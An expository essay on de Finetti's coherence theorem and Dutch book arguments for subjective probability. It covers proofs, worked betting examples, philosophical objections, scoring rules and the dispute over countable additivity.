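# De Finetti's coherence theorem and the foundations of subjective probability

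## Fair prices and what the theorem proves

De Finetti's coherence theorem concerns the prices at which a person would bet. It proves that an opponent can bet against those prices and be certain to win if and only if the prices break the ordinary rules of probability.

Bruno de Finetti (1906–1985) was an Italian mathematician who worked as a statistician in Rome and as an actuary in Trieste before he became a full professor. He thought that a probability records how sure a particular person is that an event will happen, and that the event has no probability of its own. In the preface to his *Theory of Probability*, he wrote in capitals that probability does not exist (quoted in Maggis 2023, *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti's early contributions*). On this view, two sensible people with the same evidence can give different probabilities to rain tomorrow without either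 being wrong. But if probabilities are only opinions, it is not obvious why they should obey any rules. De Finetti used his theorem to explain why they should, and why someone shouldn't, for example, be 30% sure of one thing, 40% sure of another that excludes it, and 80% sure that one or the other will happen.

He was not alone in looking for one. Galavotti, in *The notion of subjective probability*, credits the French mathematician Émile Borel with anticipating the definition of probability as degree of belief in a 1924 review of a book by John Maynard Keynes. Keynes had argued that probability is a logical relation between propositions, which people can in some sense perceive. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, replied that he perceived no such relations and suspected that nobody else did either. Ramsey wrote up his own theory, "Truth and Probability", in 1926, but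 he died in 1930 at 26, and the essay came out in 1931. According to Gillies, in *The subjective theory*, de Finetti said that he had a complete account on paper by April 1928, and he published first, in 1930. Ramsey never heard of de Finetti, who seems not to have read Ramsey until after 1937.

De Finetti published his mathematics in a 1931 paper, *Sul significato soggettivo della probabilità*, alongside an essay, *Probabilismo*, that gave the philosophy without formulas. His 1935 Paris lectures became the 1937 article *La prévision*, and his treatise followed in 1970, with an English edition in 1974. Throughout this work, he held that anyone who ascribes a property to probability must prove it. *The origins of de Finetti's critique of countable additivity* (Regazzini, 2012) recounts how he insisted on this in a published exchange with the mathematician Maurice Fréchet in 1930. Modern textbooks,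 which mostly follow Andrei Kolmogorov's 1933 axioms, assume that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add. De Finetti wanted to derive this rule from something a person does.

### Naming a price

The person names prices for gambles. A gamble is any payoff, in money or in utility (a measure of how much the person values what they get), that depends on how the world turns out. The simplest gamble is a bet on an event, which pays 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Another gamble might pay one euro for each goal in tonight's match.

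You name a price P(X) for a gamble X. An opponent then picks a stake c, positive or negative, and you gain c(X − P(X)). If c is 2, you buy two units of X at your price, and if c is −2, you sell two. De Finetti called P(X) your *prevision* of X if you would trade either way at that price, for any small stake the opponent chooses. When X is a bet on an event, your prevision is by definition your probability for that event.

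Gillies uses the example of a share dealer to explain why the opponent should choose the side of the bet. If the dealer knows that you want to sell, he gains by quoting a low price, and if he knows that you want to buy, he gains by quoting a high one. If he doesn't know which you want, he has to quote what he thinks the share is worth. De Finetti had a related worry, that a single bet may reveal a person's love or fear of risk more than their opinion. To address this, in the 1931 passage that Maggis translates, he imagined a bookmaker who must accept any bet, in either direction, on the same terms.

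The stakes have to be small because people don't price bets calmly when their savings are at risk. Ramsey objected that people won't think hard about trivial sums, and he built a theory of utility to avoid using money. Gillies thinks an intermediate sum usually works. De Finetti used money in his early papers and later leaned towards utility. He tried the method out by having his students price bets on the results of Italian football matches, and he invited the porter to join in. The porter nearly always did best because he knew more about football.

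Prices are *coherent* if no finite set of bets at those prices gives a sure loss, meaning a loss of at least some fixed positive amount however the world turns out. In symbols, there are no gambles X₁, …, Xₙ, stakes c₁, …, cₙ and amount ε > 0 such that

c₁(X₁ − P(X₁)) + … + cₙ(Xₙ − P(Xₙ)) ≤ −ε

in every possible case. A set of bets that does give a sure loss is a *Dutch book*. The formula adds up the gains from separate bets, so it takes for granted that bets which are fair one by one are also fair taken together. Philosophers call this assumption the package principle. De Finetti also had a second criterion, which replaces the bets with a penalty on squared error, and Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2013), in *Infinite Previsions and Finitely Additive Expectations*, report his proof that both criteria call for the same prices.

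### A loss that no result can prevent

Suppose that A is a home win in tonight's match and B is a draw, so that A and B exclude each other. You price the bet on A at 0.3, the bet on B at 0.4, and the bet on "A or B" at 0.8. The opponent buys the bets on A and on B from you and sells you the bet on "A or B". You take in 0.7 and pay out 0.8, so you are down 0.1 before kick-off, and nothing on the pitch can help you:

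| Result | You sold A at 0.3 | You sold B at 0.4 | You bought "A or B" at 0.8 | Your total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | −0.7 | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Draw | +0.3 | −0.6 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Away win | +0.3 | +0.4 | −0.8 | −0.1 |

If you had priced "A or B" at 0.6, the opponent would have reversed every trade and you would again have lost 0.1. The loss always equals the gap between P(A or B) and P(A) + P(B), so you can avoid it only by making the two equal.

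The opponent needs only one bet to exploit a violation of any of the other rules. If you price the bet on A at −0.1, the opponent buys it, so you pay the opponent 0.1 to take it and owe another 1 if A happens. If you price a bet on a certain event at 0.9, the opponent buys it, and you collect 0.9 and pay out 1. If you price it at 1.1, the opponent sells it to you, and you pay 1.1 for a sure 1.

### The theorem and its proof

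A *finitely additive probability* gives every event a number that is never negative, gives the certain event 1, and gives "one of these finitely many events occurs" the sum of their numbers whenever the events exclude each other. De Finetti's theorem is an equivalence:

> A set of prices for bets on events is coherent if and only if it extends to a finitely additive probability on all the events you can form from them with "and", "or" and "not".

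The theorem requires that the prices extend to a probability because a person may not have priced every event. Someone who has priced A and "A or B" but not B has not yet violated the addition rule, but they must be able to fill in the missing prices and still satisfy all the rules.

One direction of the theorem has a short proof. Suppose your prices agree with some finitely additive probability Q, and the opponent chooses any finite set of bets. Under Q, a bet on an event A with stake c has expected gain c(Q(A) − P(A)), which is 0 because P(A) = Q(A). Your expected gain from the whole set is therefore 0. If the set lost you at least ε > 0 in every case, your expected gain would be at most −ε, so no finite set of bets can guarantee you such a loss.

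The other direction has a geometric proof, which *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* credits to de Finetti. For finitely many events, we can write each possible case as a list of 1s and 0s, with a 1 for each event that happens. For the events A, B and "A or B", a home win is (1, 0, 1), a draw is (0, 1, 1) and an away win is (0, 0, 0). We can treat these lists as points in space, along with your prices, (0.3, 0.4, 0.8).

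The weighted averages of the case points, with weights that are not negative and add up to 1, form the *convex hull* of the cases, which in this example is a flat triangle. The weights are the probabilities of the separate cases, so each point's coordinate for an event is the event's probability, the total weight of the cases in which it happens. Your prices therefore extend to a probability exactly when their point lies in the hull. In the triangle, the coordinate for "A or B" equals the coordinate for A plus the coordinate for B, so the point (0.3, 0.4, 0.8) is outside it.

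Suppose, then, that your price point p lies outside the hull, and let p* be the point of the hull nearest to p. The opponent uses the differences d = p − p* as stakes, one for each event. Take any case w. The straight line from p* to w stays inside the hull, so it cannot start out in a direction that gets closer to p, because then p* would not have been the nearest point. In symbols, d · (w − p*) ≤ 0, where the dot means "multiply matching coordinates and add". Your total gain in case w is

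d · (w − p) = d · (w − p*) − d · d ≤ −d · d.

You lose at least d · d, the squared distance from your prices to the hull, whatever happens. The plane through p* perpendicular to d separates your prices from all the possible cases, and d gives the losing stakes.

In the football example, the nearest point is (10/30, 13/30, 23/30), and the differences are −1/30, −1/30 and +1/30. Multiplying them by 30 gives the trades in the table: selling one bet on A, selling one on B, and buying one on "A or B". The opponent can therefore find the book by mechanical calculation.

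Philosophers sometimes call the half of the theorem that shows prices which obey the rules avoid a sure loss the "converse" Dutch book theorem, as if someone had added it later. Mundici (2021), in *De Finetti for Mathematics Undergraduates*, objects that de Finetti proved both halves in 1931, and gives the page numbers. Mundici's own proof uses Gordan's theorem, a fact about tables of numbers. In the table, each row is a case, each column is a bet, and each cell contains the price minus the payoff. By Gordan's theorem, exactly one of two things is true. Either some choice of stakes on the columns makes every row total negative, or some choice of non-negative weights on the rows, not all zero, makes every column total zero. The stakes are a Dutch book, and the weights, scaled to add up to 1, are a probability.

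The result also covers gambles that are not simple bets, provided their values are bounded. As Cifarelli and Regazzini (1996) explain in *De Finetti's Contribution to Probability and Statistics*, prices for such gambles are coherent exactly when they are expected values under some finitely additive probability. The result also holds for infinite collections of events, because the test for coherence uses only finitely many bets at a time. The general proof needs the axiom of choice, and how to treat infinite sums is a separate dispute.

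Coherent prices can still allow bets that you can lose but can't win. Suppose you price some possible event at 0. Your opponent may then take that bet from you for nothing, and you lose 1 if the event happens and gain nothing if it doesn't. Your prices still pass de Finetti's test, because you don't lose in *every* case. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* wrongly claims that prices which obey the probability rules never allow such bets. Albanese (2026), in *Constructive Probability*, states under de Finetti's name a stricter condition that does exclude them, but it requires every possible case to have a probability above 0, which de Finetti did not. With infinitely many cases his test is weaker still. *The fundamental theorems of prevision and asset pricing* points out that you may then call a gamble fair when the upper limit of its gains is exactly 0.

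### Called-off bets

De Finetti defined conditional probabilities using conditional bets. P(A given B) is your price for a bet on A that is called off, with all money returned, if B does not happen. With stake c, your gain is c(A − P(A given B)) if B happens and 0 if it does not, where A equals 1 if the event A happens and 0 otherwise. Gillies quotes Ramsey's remark that people often made such bets in the eighteenth century.

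Coherence ties this price to two others:

P(A and B) = P(A given B) × P(B).

To see why, let A again be a home win, and let B now be rain during the match. You price rain at 0.5 and a home win given rain at 0.6. Suppose you buy one called-off bet on a home win given rain, and 0.6 of a unit of the bet on rain for 0.3. There are three possible outcomes.

- It stays dry. The called-off bet is void and you lose the 0.3 you spent on rain.
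- It rains and the home side fails to win. You lose 0.6 on the called-off bet and make 0.3 on rain, so you are down 0.3.
- It rains and the home side wins. You make 0.4 on the called-off bet and 0.3 on rain, so you are up 0.7.

These are the gains from a single bet on "rain and a home win" at a price of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so you have in effect already priced that bet. If you also quote 0.4 for it directly, the opponent sells it to you at 0.4 and buys the equivalent combination of bets from you at 0.3, and you lose 0.1 in all three cases.

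The standard textbook approach, Kolmogorov's, defines P(A given B) as P(A and B) divided by P(B). De Finetti instead treats the conditional price as a separate price, which you could name without having thought about the others, and proves the multiplication rule. Gillies prefers this approach because he thinks a substantial assumption should not be hidden in a mathematical definition. It also seems better suited to a theory about opinions, since people often have a view about A given B before they have any view about "A and B".

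When P(B) is 0, the multiplication rule does not constrain the price of a bet that is called off if B fails. Any price then passes the sure-loss test, even 5 for a bet that pays at most 1, because you lose nothing if B fails. De Finetti wrote in *Theory of Probability* that coherence needs strengthening here, so that prices conditional on B are coherent on the supposition that B is true. Schervish and colleagues disagree. They think it reasonable to name a sensible price in such a case, but they would not call other prices incoherent, since someone who prices B at 0 has already agreed to trades that add up to a bet at such a price.

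You hold all of these prices at one time. Whether you should change your price for A to P(A given B) once you learn that B is true is a separate question. The philosopher David Lewis gave a betting argument that you should, but it requires bets at two different times.

### How much the prices leave open

If you have priced some events coherently, the prices you can give a new event without becoming incoherent always form a closed interval, which is sometimes a single point. De Finetti called this result the fundamental theorem of probability. The logician George Boole had posed nearly the same problem in the nineteenth century, when he asked how to find the probability of an event from the probabilities of other events connected with it.

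Take P(A) = 0.6 and P(B) = 0.7, with no assumption about how A and B are related, and let x be your price for "A and B". Four cases are possible, and your prices fix the probability of each in terms of x:

- both happen: x
- only A happens: 0.6 − x
- only B happens: 0.7 − x
- neither happens: x − 0.3

None of these can be negative, so x has to lie between 0.3 and 0.6. Any price in that range is coherent, while any price outside it exposes you to a sure loss. If you say 0.2, the opponent sells you the bets on A and on B for 1.3 in total and buys "A and B" from you for 0.2. You have paid a net 1.1 for a combination of bets that never pays more than 1. If you say 0.65, the opponent sells you "A and B" at that price and buys the bet on A from you at 0.6, and the bet you hold can never pay more than the one you sold.

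The same reasoning gives the ends of the interval for any new gamble. Maggis describes both ends using combinations of the gambles you have already priced. The lower end is the highest price of a combination that never pays more than the new gamble, and the upper end is the lowest price of a combination that never pays less. Here the bet on A never pays less than the bet on "A and B", and it costs 0.6. The bets on A and B together, minus a sure payment of 1, never pay more than the bet on "A and B", and they cost 0.3.

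If none of the events you have priced bears on the new one, any price from 0 to 1 is coherent. De Finetti's students and the porter could all have set coherent prices for the same match and disagreed on every price.

Financial traders use the same calculation to price new contracts from existing ones, and the standard theorem behind it, which dates from the 1970s, is very close to de Finetti's. Maggis finds one difference, which is that coherence excludes only a guaranteed profit of at least some fixed amount, while finance usually also excludes trades that cannot lose money and might make some.

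The names of these results vary between sources. Albanese uses "fundamental theorem" for the coherence theorem itself, while Mundici reserves it for the result about intervals. Statisticians usually use "de Finetti's theorem" for a third result, about exchangeable sequences, which are sequences of events whose probabilities do not depend on the order of the successes and failures.

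## Does a sure loss show that beliefs are irrational?

De Finetti's theorem concerns prices. A person could accept every line of its proof and still be 60% sure that it will rain and 60% sure that it won't. To show that something is wrong with those beliefs, philosophers use the *Dutch book argument*. Its conclusion is *probabilism*, the claim that rational credences (degrees of belief, expressed as numbers from 0 to 1) obey the rules of probability. It has three premises:

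1. Your credence in an event fixes your fair price for a bet on it, so if you are 60% sure of rain, 0.6 is your fair price for a bet that pays 1 if it rains.
2. If your fair prices break the rules of probability, some set of bets at those prices gives you a sure loss.
3. If your credences expose you to a sure loss, there is something irrational about the credences themselves.

Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, sets out the argument in much the same way. He notes that the argument is valid and the theorem is mathematical, so a critic has to attack either the link between credences and prices or the link between losses and irrationality. Critics have also attacked the package principle, on which the theorem relies.

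### Does a credence fix a price?

De Finetti defined a person's credence as the price at which they would bet. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, objects that credences do much more than set prices. If you become more confident that there is a stranger in your house, you will pay more for a bet on it, but you will also become more afraid. If the credence were only a willingness to bet, it would be a mystery why you also became more afraid. Christensen concludes that credences justify betting prices rather than being defined by them. Someone who is 60% sure of rain *should* regard 0.6 as a fair price, at least if nothing else affects what the bet is worth to them.

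The prices at which people will bet often depend on more than their beliefs, because an extra euro is worth less to people the more they have. Suppose you have 10,000 euros, each doubling of your wealth is worth the same to you, and you are exactly 50% sure of a home win. You would pay at most about 3,820 euros for a bet that pays 10,000, and you would want at least 6,180 to sell the same bet. If the bet pays only 100, the two figures are 49.88 and 50.12. This is why de Finetti insisted on small stakes. *Beyond Finite Additivity* (Howson, 2024) reports that de Finetti treated small sums of money as an acceptable approximation to a rigorous argument in terms of utility. That seems a good answer, apart from Ramsey's worry about trivial sums.

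You can also avoid a sure loss by refusing to bet. Jackson and Pargetter replied in 1976 by imagining that you have to post prices and let an opponent choose the bets. They argued that incoherence would be irrational in that situation, and tried to extend the conclusion to people who aren't forced to bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* casts doubt on this because forced betting can make your prices differ from your credences. Suppose you have to price a bet that some enormous number is prime. Arithmetic settles the question, so any price strictly between 0 and 1 allows a sure loss, while a price of 0 or 1 might be right. You may therefore do better to post 0 or 1, even though being 50% sure is more reasonable if you haven't done the arithmetic.

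### One price or two?

De Finetti's method requires you to buy and sell at the same price. *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision* (Vicig and Seidenfeld, 2011) describes a version with two prices, which the statistician Cedric Smith proposed in 1961. You might buy a bet on A at any price up to 0.53, sell it at any price of 0.73 or more, and decline to trade in between. Theories of this kind are called *imprecise probability*.

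Suppose you will pay at most 0.53 for a bet that pays 1 if A is true and nothing otherwise, and you will sell that bet for no less than 0.73. Selling it at 0.73 has the same results as buying a bet on not-A at 0.27. Your highest buying prices for A and not-A therefore add up to 0.8, whereas the probability rules require your credences in them to add up to 1. Yet no opponent can guarantee a profit from you. You can avoid a sure loss without having credences that obey the rules, unless rationality also requires you to name a single price for both buying and selling.

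De Finetti and the American statistician Leonard Savage argued in 1962 that you would do better with a single price. They imagined 100 tickets that each pay 100 euros if A happens, on sale at 1 euro, 2 euros and so on up to 100, and another 100 tickets on not-A at the same prices. Someone with a probability of 0.63 for A buys the first 63 tickets on A and the first 37 on not-A. Someone with Smith's two prices, they thought, buys only 53 and 27:

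| Buyer | Cost of tickets | Gain if A happens | Gain if A does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| One price, 0.63 | 2,719 | 3,581 | 981 |
| Two prices, 0.53 and 0.73 | 1,809 | 3,491 | 891 |

The buyer with two prices ends up 90 euros worse off either way. But Vicig and Seidenfeld reply that this buyer has no reason to judge each ticket on its own. A person with two prices can still see when one combination of tickets is better than another whatever happens, and can buy the better one. The example therefore counts against a bad way of using two prices, but doesn't show that you need only one.

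De Finetti also thought that a range of prices reflects incomplete knowledge of a person's opinion. Similarly, if you know only the longest and shortest sides of a triangle, you can only give a range for its area, even though the area is definite. The analogy holds only if the person has a definite opinion, which defenders of imprecise probability deny.

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an experiment with an urn of red, black and yellow chips. You know that one third are red, but not how the rest divide between black and yellow. Most people would rather win 1,000 euros on red than on black, but would also rather win it on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If someone has a single probability for each colour, the first choice makes sense only if black has a probability below 1/3, and the second only if yellow does. Both can't be true, because black and yellow together have a probability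 of 2/3. But both choices make sense for someone who allows black any probability from 0 to 2/3 and picks the bet with the better worst case. It is hard to see why this caution must be irrational, so the demand for a single price looks like a substantial assumption.

### Prices from expected utility

Pettigrew considers a different objection, from the philosopher Brian Hedden, which arises even if money has constant value and everyone is willing to bet. Take Cináed, who is 60% sure that it will rain and only 20% sure that it won't. If his credence fixes his price, he should agree to sell, for £65, a bet that pays £100 if it rains. But Hedden thinks that we should judge an action by adding up the values of its outcomes, each multiplied by our credence in it, even if our credences are incoherent. By that method the sale is worth

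0.6 × (−35) + 0.2 × 65 = −8,

while refusing is worth 0, so Cináed should refuse.

On Hedden's method, Cináed's fair price is £75 for the bet on rain and £25 for the same bet on no rain. These add up to £100, so his prices are coherent even though his credences aren't. Likewise, someone with credences of 0.6 in both A and not-A would price each bet at 0.5, so an opponent couldn't use those prices to guarantee a profit.

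Pettigrew offers two repairs. One is to allow people to set their prices rationally by either method. The argument then needs a slightly stronger final premise, that credences are irrational if they *permit* choices that add up to a sure loss. In support, he observes that calculating expected utility can yield conflicting recommendations for an incoherent person. Suppose Cináed's credences are 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, but 0.2 in each of "rain with wind" and "rain without wind", and 0.3 in each of the two dry cases. If he has to bet on either rain or no rain at equal prices, the two-way division favours rain and the four-way division favours no rain. Hedden's answer is that such credences are irrational.

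The other repair accepts Hedden's method and does without a set of bets. Suppose there are three possible cases, and your credences are 0.7 in the first, 0 in "second or third", 0.8 in "first or second" and 0 in the third. You can choose between two options:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Your expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 78 | 77 | 77 | 0.7 × 78 + 0 × 77 = 54.6 |
| Option B | 74 | 74 | 75 | 0.8 × 74 + 0 × 75 = 59.2 |

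Pettigrew proves that credences can lead someone to choose option B when option A is better in every case, unless those credences are a probability function multiplied by a constant above 0 and no greater than 1. Someone who halved all their coherent credences would therefore still avoid such choices.

To deal with that person, Pettigrew restores the original link between credence and price for one special case. Suppose Dima and Esther both have credence 0 that it will stay dry, but Dima has credence 0.01 that it will rain and Esther has 0.99. Under expected utility theory, both should pay anything up to £100 for a bet that pays £100 if it rains. Pettigrew thinks Dima is surely allowed to refuse to pay more than £1. If her credence sets her price here, then by the same rule anyone who has credence 0 in an impossible event and less than 1 in a certain one is open to a sure loss.

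This second repair is more convincing, because it needs only a choice between two options where one is plainly better. It still relies on the rule that you value an option by multiplying each possible payoff by your credence in it and adding the results. Someone who doubts that credences should add up may see no reason to accept a rule that adds them.

### The package principle

In the football example, you regarded each bet as fair on its own. The conclusion that you should also regard all three together as fair depends on the package principle, which the philosopher Frederic Schick challenged in 1986.

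The package principle already contains the rule that probabilities add. If A and B exclude each other, a bet on A and a bet on B together pay exactly what a bet on "A or B" pays. If your fair prices are 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B, then by the package principle 0.7 is a fair price for the pair. It is also a fair price for the bet on "A or B", provided that you price bets with the same payoffs equally. This derivation doesn't use an opponent or a sure loss, and anyone who doubts that credences should add has the same reason to doubt the package principle.

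The principle that someone who would accept each of several bets separately would also accept them together fails in some ordinary cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a man with 4 dollars who needs 2 for the bus. He would happily risk 2 dollars on either of two bets for a chance to win the price of a magazine, but he won't take both because he might then have to walk home. Howson reports that de Finetti assumed the principle openly, calling it "the hypothesis of rigidity with respect to risk", and admitted that it is strictly false because people are averse to risk. De Finetti defended it as an approximation, since the rules of finite probability require combining at most three bets, and three small bets won't change anyone's circumstances much.

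Christensen responds by restricting the argument to a *simple agent*, who cares only about money and values every dollar equally. For this agent, one bet can't change what another is worth. Christensen concedes that the argument still relies on the general idea that beliefs should fit together, but he thinks this idea would appeal to someone with no view about whether probabilities add.

However, Ellsberg's urn suggests that the problem isn't only about money. A cautious simple agent might pay just 20 cents for a bet of one euro on black, and the same for one on yellow, because either colour could be rare. But the agent knows that the chip has a 2/3 probability of being black or yellow, so the two bets together are worth about 67 cents. Each bet removes the uncertainty in the other. Smaller stakes wouldn't change this, and a defender of the package principle has to say that the agent's caution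 about each bet was irrational.

### Sure losses and sure gains

Suppose that credences do fix prices and that bets that are fair separately are also fair together. Someone who prices both A and not-A at 0.6 loses 0.2 for sure if they buy both bets, since they pay 1.2 and get back 1. But if they sell both bets, they gain 0.2 for sure. Hájek (2008), in *Arguments For – Or Against – Probabilism?*, argues that the usual Dutch book argument is invalid because, if a possible sure loss were a reason to be coherent, a possible sure gain would be just as good a reason to be incoherent.

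Hájek repairs the argument by counting all the bets that a person regards as fair *or favourable*. If you think 0.5 is a fair price for a bet, you will also buy it at 0.4. Coherent people can then make sure gains too. For example, someone with credences of 0.5 in A and in not-A would buy bets on both at 0.4 each and be certain to make 0.2. But only incoherent people can make a sure loss. The proof that coherent prices rule out a sure loss still works, because a coherent person expects to gain at least 0 from each fair or favourable bet.

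This restores the difference between coherent and incoherent people, but doesn't yet show that incoherence is irrational. You may never meet an opponent clever enough to exploit you, and someone might offer you a prize for having incoherent credences. If incoherence were a fault only because it loses you money, it would not be a fault in such cases. Many defenders of the argument therefore treat the loss as a symptom of some other fault.

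### Valuing the same thing in two ways

Ramsey mentioned the "cunning bettor" only in passing. He wrote that if someone's degrees of belief broke the laws of probability, their choices would depend on how the options were presented, "which would be absurd". The philosopher Brian Skyrms took this to be Ramsey's real argument and thought the bettor only made it vivid. In the football example, you value a pair of bets differently from a single bet that pays exactly the same, so you contradict yourself about what that payoff is worth, whether or not anyone takes your money.

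In the most persuasive version of the argument, a sure loss shows that you have valued the same option in two different ways. This explains why a sure loss seems worse than an ordinary bad bet. An opponent who beats you by knowing more about football hasn't shown that you were irrational, but one who needs only your own prices to beat you has found a flaw in them. The argument doesn't cover every case, though. Someone who doesn't know that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved may be less than certain of it, which breaks the rules if every mathematical truth must have probability 1. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, this person need not have valued anything in two ways. The argument also still relies on the package principle to treat two bets together as the same option as a single bet.

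Christensen tries to locate the fault in a person's beliefs rather than in their desires or choices. He argues that the credences of a simple agent, who values only money, justify regarding certain bets as fair. If those bets together guarantee a loss, the odds are defective, and so are the credences that justified them. He thinks the agent's love of money only helps us see the defect, and he sees no reason why the same credences should be sound in someone with richer values. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that credences justify a bet only in combination with preferences, so the example can't show which of the two is at fault.

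Colin Howson prefers a comparison with logic. In *De Finetti, Countable Additivity, Consistency and Coherence* (2008), he notes that de Finetti often called his constraints logical but never tried to relate them to consistency in deductive logic. Howson and Peter Urbach had earlier proposed that, just as a set of beliefs is inconsistent if its members can't all be true, a set of credences is inconsistent if the matching prices can't all be fair. This account doesn't need to predict how anyone will bet. But you can be 50% sure of a mathematical claim and know that 0.5 isn't a fair price for a bet on it, because the claim is either necessarily true or necessarily false. The account also has to assume that a package of individually fair bets is fair.

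### Squared error instead of bets

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane explain in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence* that de Finetti introduced a second criterion because he worried that people might choose their prices according to what they thought their opponent believed. Under this criterion there is no opponent. People state a number for each event and incur a penalty, now called the *Brier score*, equal to the squared difference between the number and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. A set of numbers fails the criterion if some other set would have a lower total penalty whatever happens.

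If you state 0.6 for both A and not-A, your penalty is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether A is true or false. Stating 0.5 for both reduces it to 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. The proof uses the same geometry as the theorem about bets. The coherent point nearest to your numbers is closer to every possible case than your numbers are, and moving there cuts your penalty by at least the squared distance you move. Here that is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, the same amount you would be sure to lose if an opponent used the differences of 0.1 as stakes. If your numbers are coherent, no such improvement is possible.

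Squared error also rewards honesty. If you are 60% sure of an event and say so, your expected penalty is 0.24, and if you say 65% it rises to 0.2425. A penalty rule is *proper* if stating your real probability always gives you a lower expected penalty than stating any other number.

The philosopher James Joyce used this idea in 1998 to defend probabilism without mentioning bets or payments. He treated the penalty as a measure of how far a person's credences are from the truth. If your credences are incoherent, at least one coherent set of credences is closer to the truth however things turn out, and you can work this out before you know any of the outcomes. Since belief aims to represent the world accurately, Joyce concluded that incoherent credences are defective as beliefs. This *accuracy argument* avoids the difficulties about money, refusing to bet and hostile opponents.

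This result depends on the choice of penalty, but squared error isn't the only one that works, as Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*. They assumed that the penalty is proper, that it changes continuously with the stated number, and that the total is the sum of the penalties for separate events. Under any such rule, for each incoherent forecast, some coherent one gets a lower penalty in every case, and no other forecast does at least as well as a coherent one in every case. Their proof replaces ordinary distance with a divergence derived from the penalty rule.

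*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) notes that later proofs no longer require the total to be a sum but still assume continuity. Schervish and colleagues found that, without continuity, an incoherent forecast may have no coherent alternative that does at least as well whatever happens.

The requirement that the rule be proper is harder to justify. Suppose we measure error by the absolute difference between the probability and the outcome, instead of its square. If you give probabilities of 1/3 to a home win, a draw and an away win, your total error is 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3 whatever the result. If you give all three 0, your total error is only 1. The incoherent forecast always has the smaller error, even though it treats all three results as impossible when one of them must happen. A much smaller change to the rule also undermines the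 argument. If we raise the difference to the power 2.01 instead of 2, stating about 0.335 for each result gives a smaller error than stating 1/3, whatever the result.

Defenders can reply that these rules are bad measures of accuracy because they reward people for misreporting their probabilities. But the definition of a proper rule covers only people whose credences in an event and its negation add up to 1. Someone with credences of 0.6 in both A and not-A who used them to calculate their expected squared error would minimise it by stating 0.5 for A. So squared error gives people who already obey the probability rules a reason to report honestly, but it can give others a reason to misreport. Someone who doubts probabilism could reasonably ask for another reason to measure accuracy this way.

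## Finite or countable additivity

De Finetti's theorem shows that coherent prices add up over any finite number of mutually exclusive events. Kolmogorov's axioms, which most mathematicians use, also require *countable additivity*, under which the probability that one of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. For example, if you toss a fair coin until it lands heads, the probability that this takes exactly n tosses is 1/2ⁿ, so the probability that it ever lands heads is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

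The theorem doesn't yield this rule because the test for coherence uses only finitely many bets at a time. Every finitely additive probability passes the test, including those that aren't countably additive. Regazzini presents this as de Finetti's proof that a probability need not be countably additive. Kolmogorov made the rule an axiom but claimed little for it. *Beyond Finite Additivity* quotes his remark that it "has been found expedient in researches of the most diverse sort". Mathematicians use it, for instance, to prove the strong law of large numbers, which implies that the proportion of heads in an endless series of fair tosses converges to 1/2 with probability 1.

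### A lottery with infinitely many tickets

Suppose a lottery has one ticket for each of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, exactly one ticket will win, and you give every ticket the same probability of winning. If that probability were 1/1000, the first 1,001 tickets would have a total probability above 1, which finite additivity rules out. Any other positive probability leads to the same problem, so each ticket must have probability 0. Under countable additivity, the probability that some ticket wins would then be 0 + 0 + 0 + … = 0, even though one is certain to win, so nobody could consistently consider all the tickets equally likely.

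The opinion that every ticket in an infinite lottery is equally likely to win is coherent by de Finetti's test. To assign a probability to a set of tickets, find the proportion of the first n tickets that belong to it and take the limit as n grows. Each single ticket gets 0, the even-numbered tickets get 1/2, and the multiples of ten get 1/10. These limits are finitely additive. For some sets the proportion has no limit, but coherent probabilities can always be extended to further events, so those sets can be assigned probabilities too.

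De Finetti thought that a rule of consistency should not forbid you to consider every ticket in an infinite lottery equally likely to win. Countable additivity allows only lopsided opinions about the lottery, so you must favour some tickets even if you have no reason to. For some number N, the first N tickets must have at least 99% of the probability, which leaves at most 1% for the infinitely many others. De Finetti found it strange that "a formal axiom, instead of being neutral" between opinions, should have this effect. In Howson's account, he rejected countable additivity because it conflicted with his view of what a genuine consistency rule can cover. He was still happy to use it where it suited the problem, and objected only to making it compulsory.

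This is a good argument, but the opinion it defends has an odd consequence. Whatever number you name, you have to be certain that the winning number will be larger. De Finetti used this to show that the strong law of large numbers can fail. Suppose someone secretly draws a number n from the lottery, tosses a fair coin n times, and then makes every later toss land tails. You are certain that n is greater than a billion, so you expect the first billion tosses to behave exactly like fair ones. You are also certain that every toss after some point will land tails, so you expect the proportion of heads to approach 0.

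### Convention or proof?

De Finetti published these doubts in a 1930 paper on limits in probability, and Fréchet replied. Regazzini summarises their exchange of four open letters. Fréchet agreed that countable additivity does not follow from finite additivity. But he proposed treating probability like length and area, for which mathematicians had adopted countable additivity by definition and accepted that some sets have no length. The events in de Finetti's examples would then have no definite probability.

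De Finetti answered that "probability" already means something, so a convention can't settle its properties. He thought that if each event in an infinite sequence is practically impossible, there is a true answer to whether it is also practically impossible that at least one of them occurs, and that this answer has to be proved. Countable additivity can fail even if we exclude strange events. If you cut the interval from 0 to 1 at 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, every piece is an ordinary interval, and a finitely additive probability can still give 0 to each piece and 1 to the whole.

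Fréchet then attempted a proof from frequencies. He argued that in any series of trials, the proportions with each outcome add up to 1, so the probabilities they measure should also add up to 1. De Finetti replied with repeated draws from the infinite lottery, in which you would expect never to see the same ticket twice. After n draws, n tickets would each have a frequency of 1/n. These frequencies always add up to 1, but the frequency of any particular ticket shrinks to 0 as the draws continue.

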